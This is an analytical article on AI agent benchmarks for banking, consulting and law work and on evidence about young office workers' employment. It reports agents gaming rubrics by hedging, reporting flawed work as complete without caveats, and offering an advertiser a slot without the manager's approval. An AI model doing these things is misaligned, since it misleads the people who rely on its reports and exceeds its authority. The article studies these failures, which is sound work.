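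Some of the 24 points from the revision reflect work that Opus 5 could already do in July but got no credit for, because the task was ambiguous or a tool didn't work. That supports Brand and Burnham's suspicion that the first version understated what the models could do.

Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, still uses the January tasks. By late November its best result was 59.1%, from Qwen4 Max, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The top score on nearly the same tasks had therefore more than doubled since January, and Mercor's revision did not contribute to that rise. The best models would probably score higher still. Gemini 3.5 Flash was second with 47.1%, and the Gemini 4 models, which Artificial Analysis had not run, would almost certainly have beaten that. However, Mercor's new grading sharply lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score, while Artificial Analysis gives it nearly its full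 score. Artificial Analysis may still be giving credit for hedged answers, which could have raised Qwen4 Max's score too.

### The rise since September

The clearest evidence for Foody's argument is the rise in scores within version 1.1, because the tasks and the grader stayed the same. The top score rose 15.6 points in about ten weeks, from 68.6% to 84.2%. The margins of error for those scores are 4.9 and 4.3 points, respectively. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is about 6.5 points, so the true gain was probably between 9 and 22 points.

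The best agent's failure rate roughly halved between September and November, from 31.4% of tasks for Fable 5.1 to 15.8% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Nearly all of this improvement had happened by 23 October, when Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4%, 1.8 points below Carbon. That difference is well within the margin of error.

The gains were uneven across the professions. The table gives the best score in each, which often belongs to a different model.

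| Profession | January (1.0) | September (1.1) | November (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 27.3% | 71.3% | 86.9% |
| Management consulting | 22.7% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Corporate law | 25.9% | 73.4% | 76.7% |

The best score in consulting was the lowest of any profession in January and the highest in November. Between September and November, the best scores in banking and consulting each rose by about 15 points, while the best score in law rose by 3.3. With 80 tasks per profession, the margin of error is about eight points, so agents may not have improved at legal work in that time.

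One possible reason is that many banking and consulting tasks end in a number. In Mercor's sample consulting task, the agent must calculate a revenue figure, a difference in market share and a revenue gap to the nearest dollar. An agent that reliably finds the right data and follows the rounding rule passes. A law task may require the agent to apply several sources to one set of facts and reach a conclusion that lawyers could dispute. Faulty rubrics could also explain some of the remaining law failures, since auditors would have had more trouble removing faults where the answer isn't a number.

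### Training for the test

Even if all these figures are accurate, they may not mean that agents got better at office work. Mercor released the January tasks with their reference answers, so developers could have trained their models on them. Developers could also have legitimately bought similar practice tasks from Mercor.

Models could score well by repeating answers they saw in training. Mercor forbids training on the tasks of either version, but it can't easily detect violations, and copies of the tasks can end up in the web text that models learn from. Version 1.1 doesn't reduce this risk, because Mercor offers all 240 tasks for download with their reference answers.

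However, memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the rise. The emails and documents that Mercor added for version 1.1 were new in September, and agents did much better when they searched them. Fable 5.1 gained 24.3% on a task from finding this information, whereas an agent that already knew the answers would have gained little. This evidence is weaker for the Gemini 4 models, which came out a month or more later. Their biggest gains were also in the two professions where answers are often short numbers, which would be easy to memorise.

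Training on similar tasks is the more serious possibility, because Mercor itself has shown how well it works. Applied Compute, which had trained GLM 4.6 for Mercor in January, then trained the newer GLM 4.7 on almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported on 24 February that the trained model ranked first in law, with a Pass@1 of 26.6%. It ranked fourth overall by mean score, while GLM 4.7 without this training ranked seventeenth.

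In June, Mercor (2026) announced an even larger effect. Trajectory Labs had used its own training method to raise GPT-OSS-120B, a free model, from its January score of 5% on APEX-Agents to 25%, slightly above the highest score in January. Mercor wrote that the "curve is still climbing". It described the training material only as "real production data", so it is unclear how closely the material resembled the test.

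This result makes the score a weaker measure of general progress. If a few months of practice can add 20 points to a weak model, a developer that wants to look good on APEX-Agents can do the same with a strong one. It isn't clear from the published results how much of the rise from 24% to 84% came from such practice. The companies that make the leading models buy from Mercor, but they don't publish what they train on.

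Mercor replies that its trained models learn how to do professional work. Foody and colleagues compared GLM 4.7 before and after training. The trained model needed 43 steps per task instead of 72 and got stuck repeating a broken command less often. It ran code in 98% of its runs, up from 19%, and was better at finding the right documents. These changes would help with almost any work on files, so the improvement probably extends somewhat beyond the benchmark.

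The researchers also ran the model on two tests of academic knowledge, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and found no significant change, which shows that the training did little damage elsewhere. Because neither test involves office work, the results don't show whether the new skill carries over to other office work. Professional tasks written by someone other than Mercor would have been a better check.

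The length of the trained model's final answers also counts against Mercor's explanation. They averaged 1,956 tokens, up from 631 before training. Foody and colleagues called this a moderate increase and took it as a sign that the model was "not just scattergunning information and hoping for the best". They pointed out that the untrained model had often replied only that it couldn't find the files, which lowered its average. But the rubrics then rewarded any answer that contained the right statements, and longer answers contain more statements. The trained model's mean score in law was 54.8%, more than twice its Pass@1, which would fit a model that had learned to include more of the right statements without getting whole tasks right much more often. A little over four months later, Mercor found that several models on its leaderboard were hedging.

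Employers can benefit when an agent has practised tasks like those in the benchmark. Law firms train their juniors on typical contracts so that they will do better on the next one, and an agent that has practised valuations is more useful to a bank than one that hasn't. But the more developers train on tasks like Mercor's, the less a high score indicates how well an agent would do other kinds of office work. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon also lead Mercor's accounting benchmark, so their strength extends beyond APEX-Agents, but Mercor's experts contributed to that test too.

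### What is left of the January conclusion

Version 1.1 suggests that the 24% score was partly due to unclear tasks and poor tools. But even if Gemini 3 Flash had gained as much from the revision as Opus 5 did, it would have passed only about 48% of the tasks, and a law firm would still have had to read its work before sending it out. The press was therefore right that agents weren't ready in January 2026.

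By December, this test gave that claim far less support. In January, a professional who gave an agent one of these tasks saved time only if she could check the answer in less than about 20 minutes. At a pass rate of 84.2%, the same calculation raises that limit to 69 minutes. Most of the tasks that journalists cited as beyond AI in January are now worth giving to an agent and checking afterward.

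Agents still fail about one task in six. In September, when the best model passed 71.3% of the banking tasks, Mercor wrote that the agents' financial models needed expert review before a deal team saw them. The failure rate has fallen since then, but errors in one of every seven or eight valuations would still be far too many for a bank that didn't check them. So the benchmark still supports the narrower claim that agents can't do this work unsupervised.

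The forecasts in the January coverage fared worse. Geo.tv had suggested that AI's takeover of office jobs was not near, and Urwin of Built In thought language models might soon reach a ceiling. Test scores can't show when jobs will disappear, but Geo.tv relied on them, and the scores it used were out of date within months. Foody's forecast was much closer and, if anything, too cautious. He expected about 50% by the end of the year, and Qwen4 Max reached 59.1% by late November, even on the unrevised January tasks.

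This benchmark can't add much more support to his argument. The best consulting score is already above 95%, and as fewer failures remain, it gets harder to tell whether the model made a mistake, the rubric was faulty or the judge graded the answer wrongly. Law, at 76.7%, is the only one of the three professions where scores can still rise much.

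## Whether passing these tasks amounts to doing the job

In November 2026 the best agent passed more than 95% of Mercor's consulting tasks. If agents soon pass nearly all the banking and law tasks as well, employers will have to decide what they still need bankers, consultants and lawyers for. There is no consensus on this, even among people who accept the scores.

### The argument for replacement

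TechCrunch argued in January that a model that could reliably answer the benchmark's legal questions could replace many lawyers. Although lawyers also go to meetings, write emails and talk to clients, much of that work exists only because people do the core tasks. A lawyer has to read up on a new regulation because she can't remember all of tax law. A bank holds internal meetings because no single analyst can build every part of a merger model in time. Firms need timesheets and performance reviews because they employ people. If agents did the core tasks, a good deal of this work would disappear without anyone having to automate it.

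A firm could employ fewer associates even if no agent can do an associate's whole job. If agents took over part of the work of five associates, the firm could give the rest, such as client calls and final checks, to two of them.

### The argument from bundles

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues the opposite in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, which draws on his work with Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Even if Amodei and Suleyman are right about the technology, he argues, the jobs need not disappear, because employers buy bundles of tasks. The outcome depends on how much it costs a firm to separate the tasks that AI can do from the rest. In a weak bundle, separation is cheap, so AI takes over those tasks and the human role shrinks. A person keeps the whole job and uses AI for parts of it when the bundle is strong, meaning that separation is expensive.

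Travel agents had a weak bundle because customers could easily book flights online without them. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Those who remained moved into planning expensive trips, and their pay caught up with the private-sector average. Garicano contrasts bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions, with accountants, who apply tax law to a particular client and sign audits that banks rely on. He expects the accountant's tasks to stay bundled together.

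He names three things that make a bundle strong:

- Nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may reveal a serious problem with the account, and passing customers back and forth between AI and people is expensive.
- Doing one task makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.
- Several contributors produce one result, and it is hard to say who caused a mistake. If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients and regulators still want somebody to hold responsible.

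Garicano adds that managers do more than process information. A building contract may set a deadline but not say who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Somebody needs the authority to decide, and the others accept the decision partly because they can sue, fire or blame that person if it goes badly. He concedes that AI could in principle gain this authority, but points out that the courts and licensing systems that support it took centuries to build.

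This argument is good for partners and managers but much weaker for junior staff, because banks and law firms have already separated junior work from the rest. A partner who asks an associate to compare two contracts has taken one task out of the bundle and written instructions for it. Mercor's tasks have the same form, and a partner could send the same instructions to an agent. Garicano accepts that the disruption of junior careers is real, though he thinks Amodei is wrong to conclude that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear.

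His first condition also depends on what AI can do, because handing customers back and forth is expensive only as long as AI handles the delicate cases badly. Legal responsibility doesn't depend on AI's abilities in this way, but it may protect only the person who signs.

### How much of the week the tasks cover

Mercor's survey of 227 professionals gives a rough idea of how large the rest of the job is. Vidgen and colleagues report these shares of working time:

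| Activity | All three | Banking | Consulting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core activities | 47.4% | 47.2% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| Meetings | 14.3% | 14.7% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Communications | 13.5% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| Administration | 10.5% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Learning | 9.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Unproductive time | 5.1% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% |

It is tempting to multiply the share of core activities by the best score on the benchmark:

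$$0.474 \times 0.842 \approx 0.40.$$

On this reckoning, agents can already do about 40% of the job. But the true figure could be lower or higher.

It could be lower because the core activities include things that the benchmark doesn't test. Lawyers spend 10.9% of their core time in contact with clients. Consultants spend about a third of theirs on presentations, client contact and feedback to staff, and only six of the 480 January tasks involved slides. An employer also has to pay someone to check the agent's work. Take a lawyer whose core activities fill half her week. Without client contact, they fill about 45% of it. If an agent passes 76.7% of those tasks, the best law score in November, and checking each answer takes a quarter of the time that doing the task would, she saves

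$$0.446 \times (0.767 - 0.25) \approx 0.23,$$

or 23% of her week.

The share of the lawyer's time saved could be higher, because Mercor's experts deliberately made the tasks difficult and because agents can also help with work outside the core tasks. If an agent passes 95% of her ordinary core tasks and halves the time she spends on communications and administration, she saves about 43% of her time. These assumptions are no less plausible than the others, so the survey and the score together show little more than that the share is substantial.

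The survey's participants had 10.8 years of experience on average, and they estimated their own hours. First-year analysts probably spend more of their time on financial models and less on clients, so the benchmark may cover more of their work than the survey average suggests.

Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many people an employer needs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans imagines a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and uses the time to understand her client's aims and test a strategy. The client gets better service from the same lawyer, but another firm might use the time saved to employ fewer lawyers.

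### Tests that include colleagues

Until recently, people who said that the rest of the job was too hard for AI could cite few test results, because few benchmarks included it. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical difficulty from organizational difficulty. A task is technically difficult if it is hard even for someone who has the goal, the information and the authority to act. It is organizationally difficult if the worker has to get these from other people. Their example is a personnel officer who has to work out employees' service dates after a merger. The arithmetic may be trivial, but the answer depends on a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant and former employees, some of whom may contradict each other or hold confidential information. Only 118 (23%) of the 522 prominent benchmarks they examined claimed to include any organizational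 difficulty.

In version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, a team's conventions are hidden in its messages, but nobody replies if the agent writes to the team. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which describes another workplace benchmark, points out that a world in APEX-Agents represents a project, not a company. Every task in a world draws on the same files, whereas employees at a real company can have access to different ones.

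*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which Mercor published in November 2026, gives an AI agent a position in a simulated organization for one working day. The 100 workdays cover 60 occupations, and language models play 482 coworkers with their own roles and goals. Work arrives by mail, chat and calendar. The tasks are easy, such as updating a schedule or answering a customer. The agent passes only if it meets every check, and more than a quarter of the checks test for things it must not do.

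On one workday, the agent acts as programming director at a television station where a network broadcast has displaced a local show. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule and told everyone concerned. However, in two of three runs it also offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved the offer. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

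The best agent, Astra, passed 68.2% of workdays in a single run. On average, agents met 92.8% of the technical checks but only 69.7% of the organizational ones. They did worst on discretion and fairness, where they met 61.3% of the organizational checks. In a typical failure, an agent refused to reveal a secret but gave it away in the wording of the refusal. Letting models reason for longer cut failures to do something required by 30%, but cut failures to hold back by only 10%.

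These figures support Garicano more directly than anything in APEX-Agents, since the agents went wrong mainly over who had the right to decide, promise or disclose something. They also share a weakness with Mercor's other work. The researchers kept only workdays that at least one of four leading models had failed, so the absolute scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary days. This selection doesn't obviously explain why organizational checks were so much harder than technical ones, although the researchers also chose technically easy situations.

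A separate team found a similar shortfall. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has to handle routine duties and a project that depends on other departments, while new events keep arriving. It solves a workday only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, although Carbon was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on APEX-Agents. With only 56 workdays, the reversal could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for 13 of the 18 models solving fewer than 20%.

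Neither test suggests that organizational work will always be beyond AI agents. An agent that gets through seven in ten full workdays without a serious mistake can do much more than answer set questions. The objection that the job also includes colleagues is a weaker reply to TechCrunch's argument now than it was in January.

### Consistency

An employer who leaves an agent to work alone needs it to succeed every time. Bennett and colleagues measured how many of the 240 tasks in version 1.1 each agent passed in all four of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest figure in September, at 56.3%, or about 135 tasks.

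As in January, agents did some tasks dependably. No model passed more than 68.6% of the tasks on average at the time, so at least four fifths of Astra's successes were on tasks it passed every time. But an employer would need more than four runs to identify the dependable tasks, because an agent that passes a task 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing it four times in a row.

On tasks that agents passed less reliably, the result often depended on how thorough the agent was. An agent might search the project's messages in one run, find the team's convention and pass, then not look for it in the next. A manager would find this hard to predict from the task alone.

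Two agents with similar average scores can differ greatly in how consistently they complete the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Guy (2026) tested agents on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, car insurance and IT support. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of the workflows in a single run, the usual measure, and 47.5% in all 20 runs. Kimi K3 passed 57.4% in a single run, about nine points fewer, but only 17.6% in all 20, about 30 points fewer.

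In CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 84.0% of workdays in at least one of three runs but only 50.0% in all three. In half of the workdays where its results varied, a failed run included an action it should not have taken. A second attempt doesn't help much in those cases, since an email promising a customer something, for example, can't be unsent.

### Errors that nobody notices

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and gets 84 right. If it marked the other 16 as doubtful, a reviewer could check those and send out the rest. If it presents all 100 as finished, the reviewer has to check every one, which may take up most of the time the agent saved.

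Agents are still poor at flagging their own doubtful work, even on tasks they have otherwise mastered. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which agents had to do using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Three models scored 98%, and the testers couldn't find a fair way to make the tasks hard enough to separate the best models. But across all the models tested, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of those the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Misreading the screen caused most of the lost points.

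*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents software assignments in simulated companies where they had to learn the requirements from colleagues. Of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as complete, 31% failed their tests.

A company could use a second AI system as the checker, but this isn't yet dependable. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled a workday well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the failed runs. When they missed a mistake, they had often described the act and approved it. In the case of the unauthorized advertising slot, the judges approved both failed workdays every time. An AI checker that has the list does much better, but someone has to write the list first, and ordinary working days don't come with one.

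### How people do on the same tasks

Vidgen and colleagues published no human pass rate for APEX-Agents, so the closest comparison is Mercor's October study of accountants, which had results favorable to AI.

In Barton's study, 12 junior accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience each worked through four scenarios about closing a company's books at the end of a month. They had to find the right figures in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, beating even the best accountant, and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton had meant to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models did too well for people to improve on their results.

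The models' lead is recent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored close to zero, and a model first passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. Claude was also much cheaper. Barton calculated that it cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants at the median American accountant's wage. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' low accuracy, but if they had met every criterion in the same time, their cost would still have been about $3.80 per criterion, 18 times Claude's.

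The study has serious limits, several of which Barton points out himself:

- The tasks mostly test close attention to instructions and files, which is what models do best. They leave out talking to clients and knowing what to ask.
- Mercor's experts had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, with traps that build on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. The writers expected a junior accountant to get only about 30% and a mid-level one 55%.
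- The participants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months.
- Twelve people and four scenarios are few. Even if the scenarios were typical, 20 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

The scenarios were also simplified. On the full accounting benchmark, the best score Mercor lists is 71.5%, by Gemini 4 Argon. The study therefore shows that AI can beat accountants at a well-defined part of their work, but the score reached 100% only because that part was well defined.

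Mercor's coworker study supports the same conclusion. Professionals who took the agent's place and worked alone met 39.6% of the checks and passed only 6.2% of the workdays. The comparison was unfair to them because they were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. Still, on the workdays where people and agents faced the same checks, the average agent was 26 percentage points ahead of people on technical checks and 21 points ahead on most organizational ones. It had no clear lead on discretion and fairness. The human results in this second comparison include work done both with and without an AI assistant, so they don't show what people could do unaided.

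Both results show how much the average accountant or manager relies on knowing the company, having time and being able to ask someone, not that she is bad at her job. An agent that can read hundreds of files in minutes relies on these less. But if much of what she knows about the company exists only in her head, she is hard to replace with another person, let alone with an agent.

### Why other tests give such different scores

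Gemini 4 Argon passed 82.4% of the tasks on APEX-Agents but scored 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark, where it ranked first. A reader would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether agents can do most professional tasks depending on which benchmark they looked at.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are two more tests of paid work. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations that take a professional about seven hours on average. Brand and Burnham write that experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and say which they prefer. When Mercor ran 213 public tasks itself, Opus 5.5 scored 88.3%.

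The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, such as 3D models, animations and floor plans. According to Scale AI, which helped build it, the median project took about 11.5 hours and paid $200. A few very long projects raise the average to 29 hours. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 the top score, 15.8%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out less than eight months earlier.

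| Test | The work | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser office work | Edits to Office files from a short brief | Partial credit for each correct item | 98% |
| GDPval | About 7 hours, with the material supplied | Comparison with a professional's output | 88.3% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Banking, consulting and law tasks in a large set of files | Every criterion met | 84.2% |
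| ORGWorld | A nine-hour day with colleagues | Every duty done, nothing prohibited | 69.6% |
| CoworkerBench | A day with colleagues | Every check met | 68.2% |
| Harvey LAB | Finished legal work such as memos and marked-up contracts | Grades on the finished document | 27.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, 11.5 hours at the median | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% |

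Scores on computer-use tests also vary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Agents' Last Exam among the tests on which the model set new records. On another, OSWorld 2.0, the model scored 72.6%, well below the 98% on browser office work.

Task length explains less of the spread in scores than one would expect. GDPval's tasks take people several times as long as those in APEX-Agents, yet its best score is slightly higher. Within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancers longer. They could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding that would take a skilled person hours.

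The type of output matters more. Most projects in the index involve producing something visual, and agents are worse at judging how something looks than at finding a number. When asked to redesign an engagement ring, Fable 5 produced a much better model than its predecessors, but the prongs that hold the stone still looked unprofessional. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was crude.

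Strict grading can also produce huge differences from small ones. If an agent meets each requirement with probability $q$, independently of the others, it meets all $n$ requirements with probability $q^n$. For an agent that gets 97% of requirements right,

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.89 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.97^{40} \approx 0.30.$$

An agent could be equally skilled at short and long tasks and still pass nearly nine in ten of the short ones but fewer than a third of the long ones. A legal memo or a marked-up contract has many more points to get right than the short messages that make up most of APEX-Agents. If the graders require all or most of those points to be right, a score of 27.4% doesn't necessarily mean that Argon is a poor lawyer. The effect is clear in Xuan's programming test, where the two leading models passed about 63% of the individual tests but finished fewer than 8% of the assignments.

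GDPval is more forgiving because it compares the agent's work with that of a person, who also makes mistakes. On a version with 132 new tasks written by Mercor's experts, Opus 5.5 scored 75.8%, about 12 points lower than on the public tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on work that resembles the public ones.

The remaining factor is how much the instructions leave out. In the browser tasks, a short brief names the edits to make. In APEX-Agents, the agent knows what to produce but has to find the right inputs and conventions. In the simulated workdays, it has to notice what its job requires. To measure how much this matters, Xuan gave two models the complete requirements at the start. The share of individual tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they finished no more of the assignments, so clearer instructions alone didn't make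 them reliable.

The most valuable part of an answer is sometimes something the client didn't ask about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a homeowner who wants to know whether selling her flat in October 2026 or January 2027 is better for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. An accountant who left this out would have served her badly. Surge AI sells training data, as Mercor does, so it too has a reason to publicize such gaps.

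In a test closer to the decision an employer faces, Epoch AI gave AI models work that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the verdict from the 11 tasks as "not yet". The best two of the six models averaged 65% of the marks, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In a later round with newer models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Eleven tasks at one small research group can't represent office work in general, but the tasks came from the staff's own work, and the staff knew what good work looked like.

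### Jobs that no benchmark covers

Together, these tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor mapped 29 benchmarks and counted a task as covered if at least five test questions corresponded to it. By that standard, only 208 of 923 American occupations have any covered tasks, and Mercor estimates that people spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

The figure is provisional and probably too high. Mercor left out many benchmarks, including those the best models have already mastered, so AI may do some of the uncovered work well. Much of the rest is physical work, which has little to do with the dispute about office jobs.

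The gaps in benchmark coverage within office work matter more. Benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks, although Mercor rates all three occupations as similarly exposed to AI. Developers and testers have concentrated on occupations with large total wages. If Garicano is right that the first jobs to be lost will be weak bundles of tasks, some of the jobs most at risk may be clerical ones with hardly any benchmark scores.

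## What has happened to office jobs

Payroll records and government surveys support TechCrunch's premise that AI had left most white-collar work "relatively unaffected" by January 2026. It holds less well for people in their early twenties looking for a first office job.

### The premise as of January 2026

The best evidence that AI had not replaced workers on a large scale came from a study from the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a Brookings article by the study's researchers, covers the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers tracked the share of American workers in each occupation. Large-scale replacement should have reduced the share in exposed occupations, where AI can save time on many tasks, but that share stayed steady. Unemployed people didn't increasingly come from those occupations either.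 The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT.

The researchers acknowledged that such a broad measure could miss trouble in a small group. Two months before TechCrunch's article, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) had identified such a group, workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for anything that affected a firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

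Office workers also had reasons other than AI to worry about their jobs. American employers announced 1,170,821 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, the most since 2020, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the jobs website Glassdoor had warned of "forever layoffs", repeated small cuts that frightened white-collar staff without making headlines. But employers blamed AI for only 54,694 of the year's cuts, less than 5%. TechCrunch was therefore right about most office workers, though probably wrong about the youngest.

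### What payroll records show

The Stanford team has since extended its data to June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, divides them into five groups, and compares employment in each group with its November 2022 level.

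Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19,$$

so these young workers held 19% fewer jobs than they would have if exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest. By the same measure the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. (The 16% in the earlier version came from a different calculation, so it isn't a point on the same line.) Older workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

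These results don't conflict with Yale's. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. A gap of 21 percentage points for those workers lowers total employment by at most

$$0.10 \times 0.57 \times 0.21 \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1.2%. A change of that size, spread over three and a half years, would hardly show in the occupational mix of the whole country.

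Judging by the records, the gap seems to come from firms not hiring young workers rather than dismissing them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, but the hiring rates of the two groups have diverged. This resembles the first stage Amodei expected, in which employers stop hiring before they replace anyone.

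The study also used Anthropic's data on its model Claude to compare occupations by how often people have AI do a task for them (automation) and how often they have it help them do the task. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower where the share of automation was one standard deviation higher. Use of AI as a helper had no such link, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. Employment trends may therefore differ between associates who use AI to check their own reasoning and those whose firms use it to draft their memos, even if the model is the same.

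Base salaries grew at similar rates in occupations more and less exposed to AI, but the data leave out bonuses, which are a large part of a banker's income.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the decline. They tested several other explanations.

Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for interest rates changed the gap for young workers from 17.9 points to 17.8. The economists' measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it could understate the effect of higher rates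 on office jobs.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is a more plausible partial explanation. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when people could do much of the work from home. Young workers' employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, and by November 2022 the two groups were roughly back where they had been before the pandemic. A correction should have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, so the decline isn't confined to technology.

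Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points and is only weakly significant. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, might have hurt young graduates. Or the adjustment might remove part of AI's own effect, since language models are best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. The payroll data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

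The biggest reason for caution is that the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, shows a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed fifths. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms, so some of the missing juniors may have found work at small or new companies. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence of a change at firms like these, but much weaker evidence of an equally large loss nationwide.

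### Why other studies of graduates disagree

Two September 2026 studies of graduates reached different conclusions. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), from the US Census Bureau, measured exposure to AI by what people had studied. A subject counts as exposed if its graduates used to go into occupations whose tasks AI can do. In the version the bureau published, graduates in the most exposed subjects had an initial employment rate 5 percentage points lower. They also earned 13% less, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

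*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. It used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, and compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years because graduates' unemployment peaks every summer. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

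| Study | Latest data | Whom it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab, in Brookings | About August 2025 | All workers | Share in exposed occupations steady |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Ages 22–25 at firms using ADP | 19% shortfall in exposed occupations |
| Orr and colleagues | Paper of September 2026 | New graduates, by subject | Employment down 5 points and earnings down 13% in the most exposed subjects |
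| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Graduates aged 22–25 | No significant rise in unemployment |

The results are more consistent than they seem. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst and now works in a shop isn't unemployed, so she doesn't appear in Fairlie and Wu's results. The payroll study counts her as a worker in a less exposed occupation, which widens the employment gap because the more exposed occupation has one fewer worker and the less exposed one has one more. Only the Census method still classifies her as exposed, based on her education.

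Fairlie and Wu's comparison of 2026 with the four previous summers would miss much of any effect that AI had already had, because by the Stanford measure most of the gap had opened by July 2025. Graduates' prospects were also poor in some of those years. University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree* cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York data showing that since 2022, unemployment has been higher among graduates aged 22 to 27 than among all workers.

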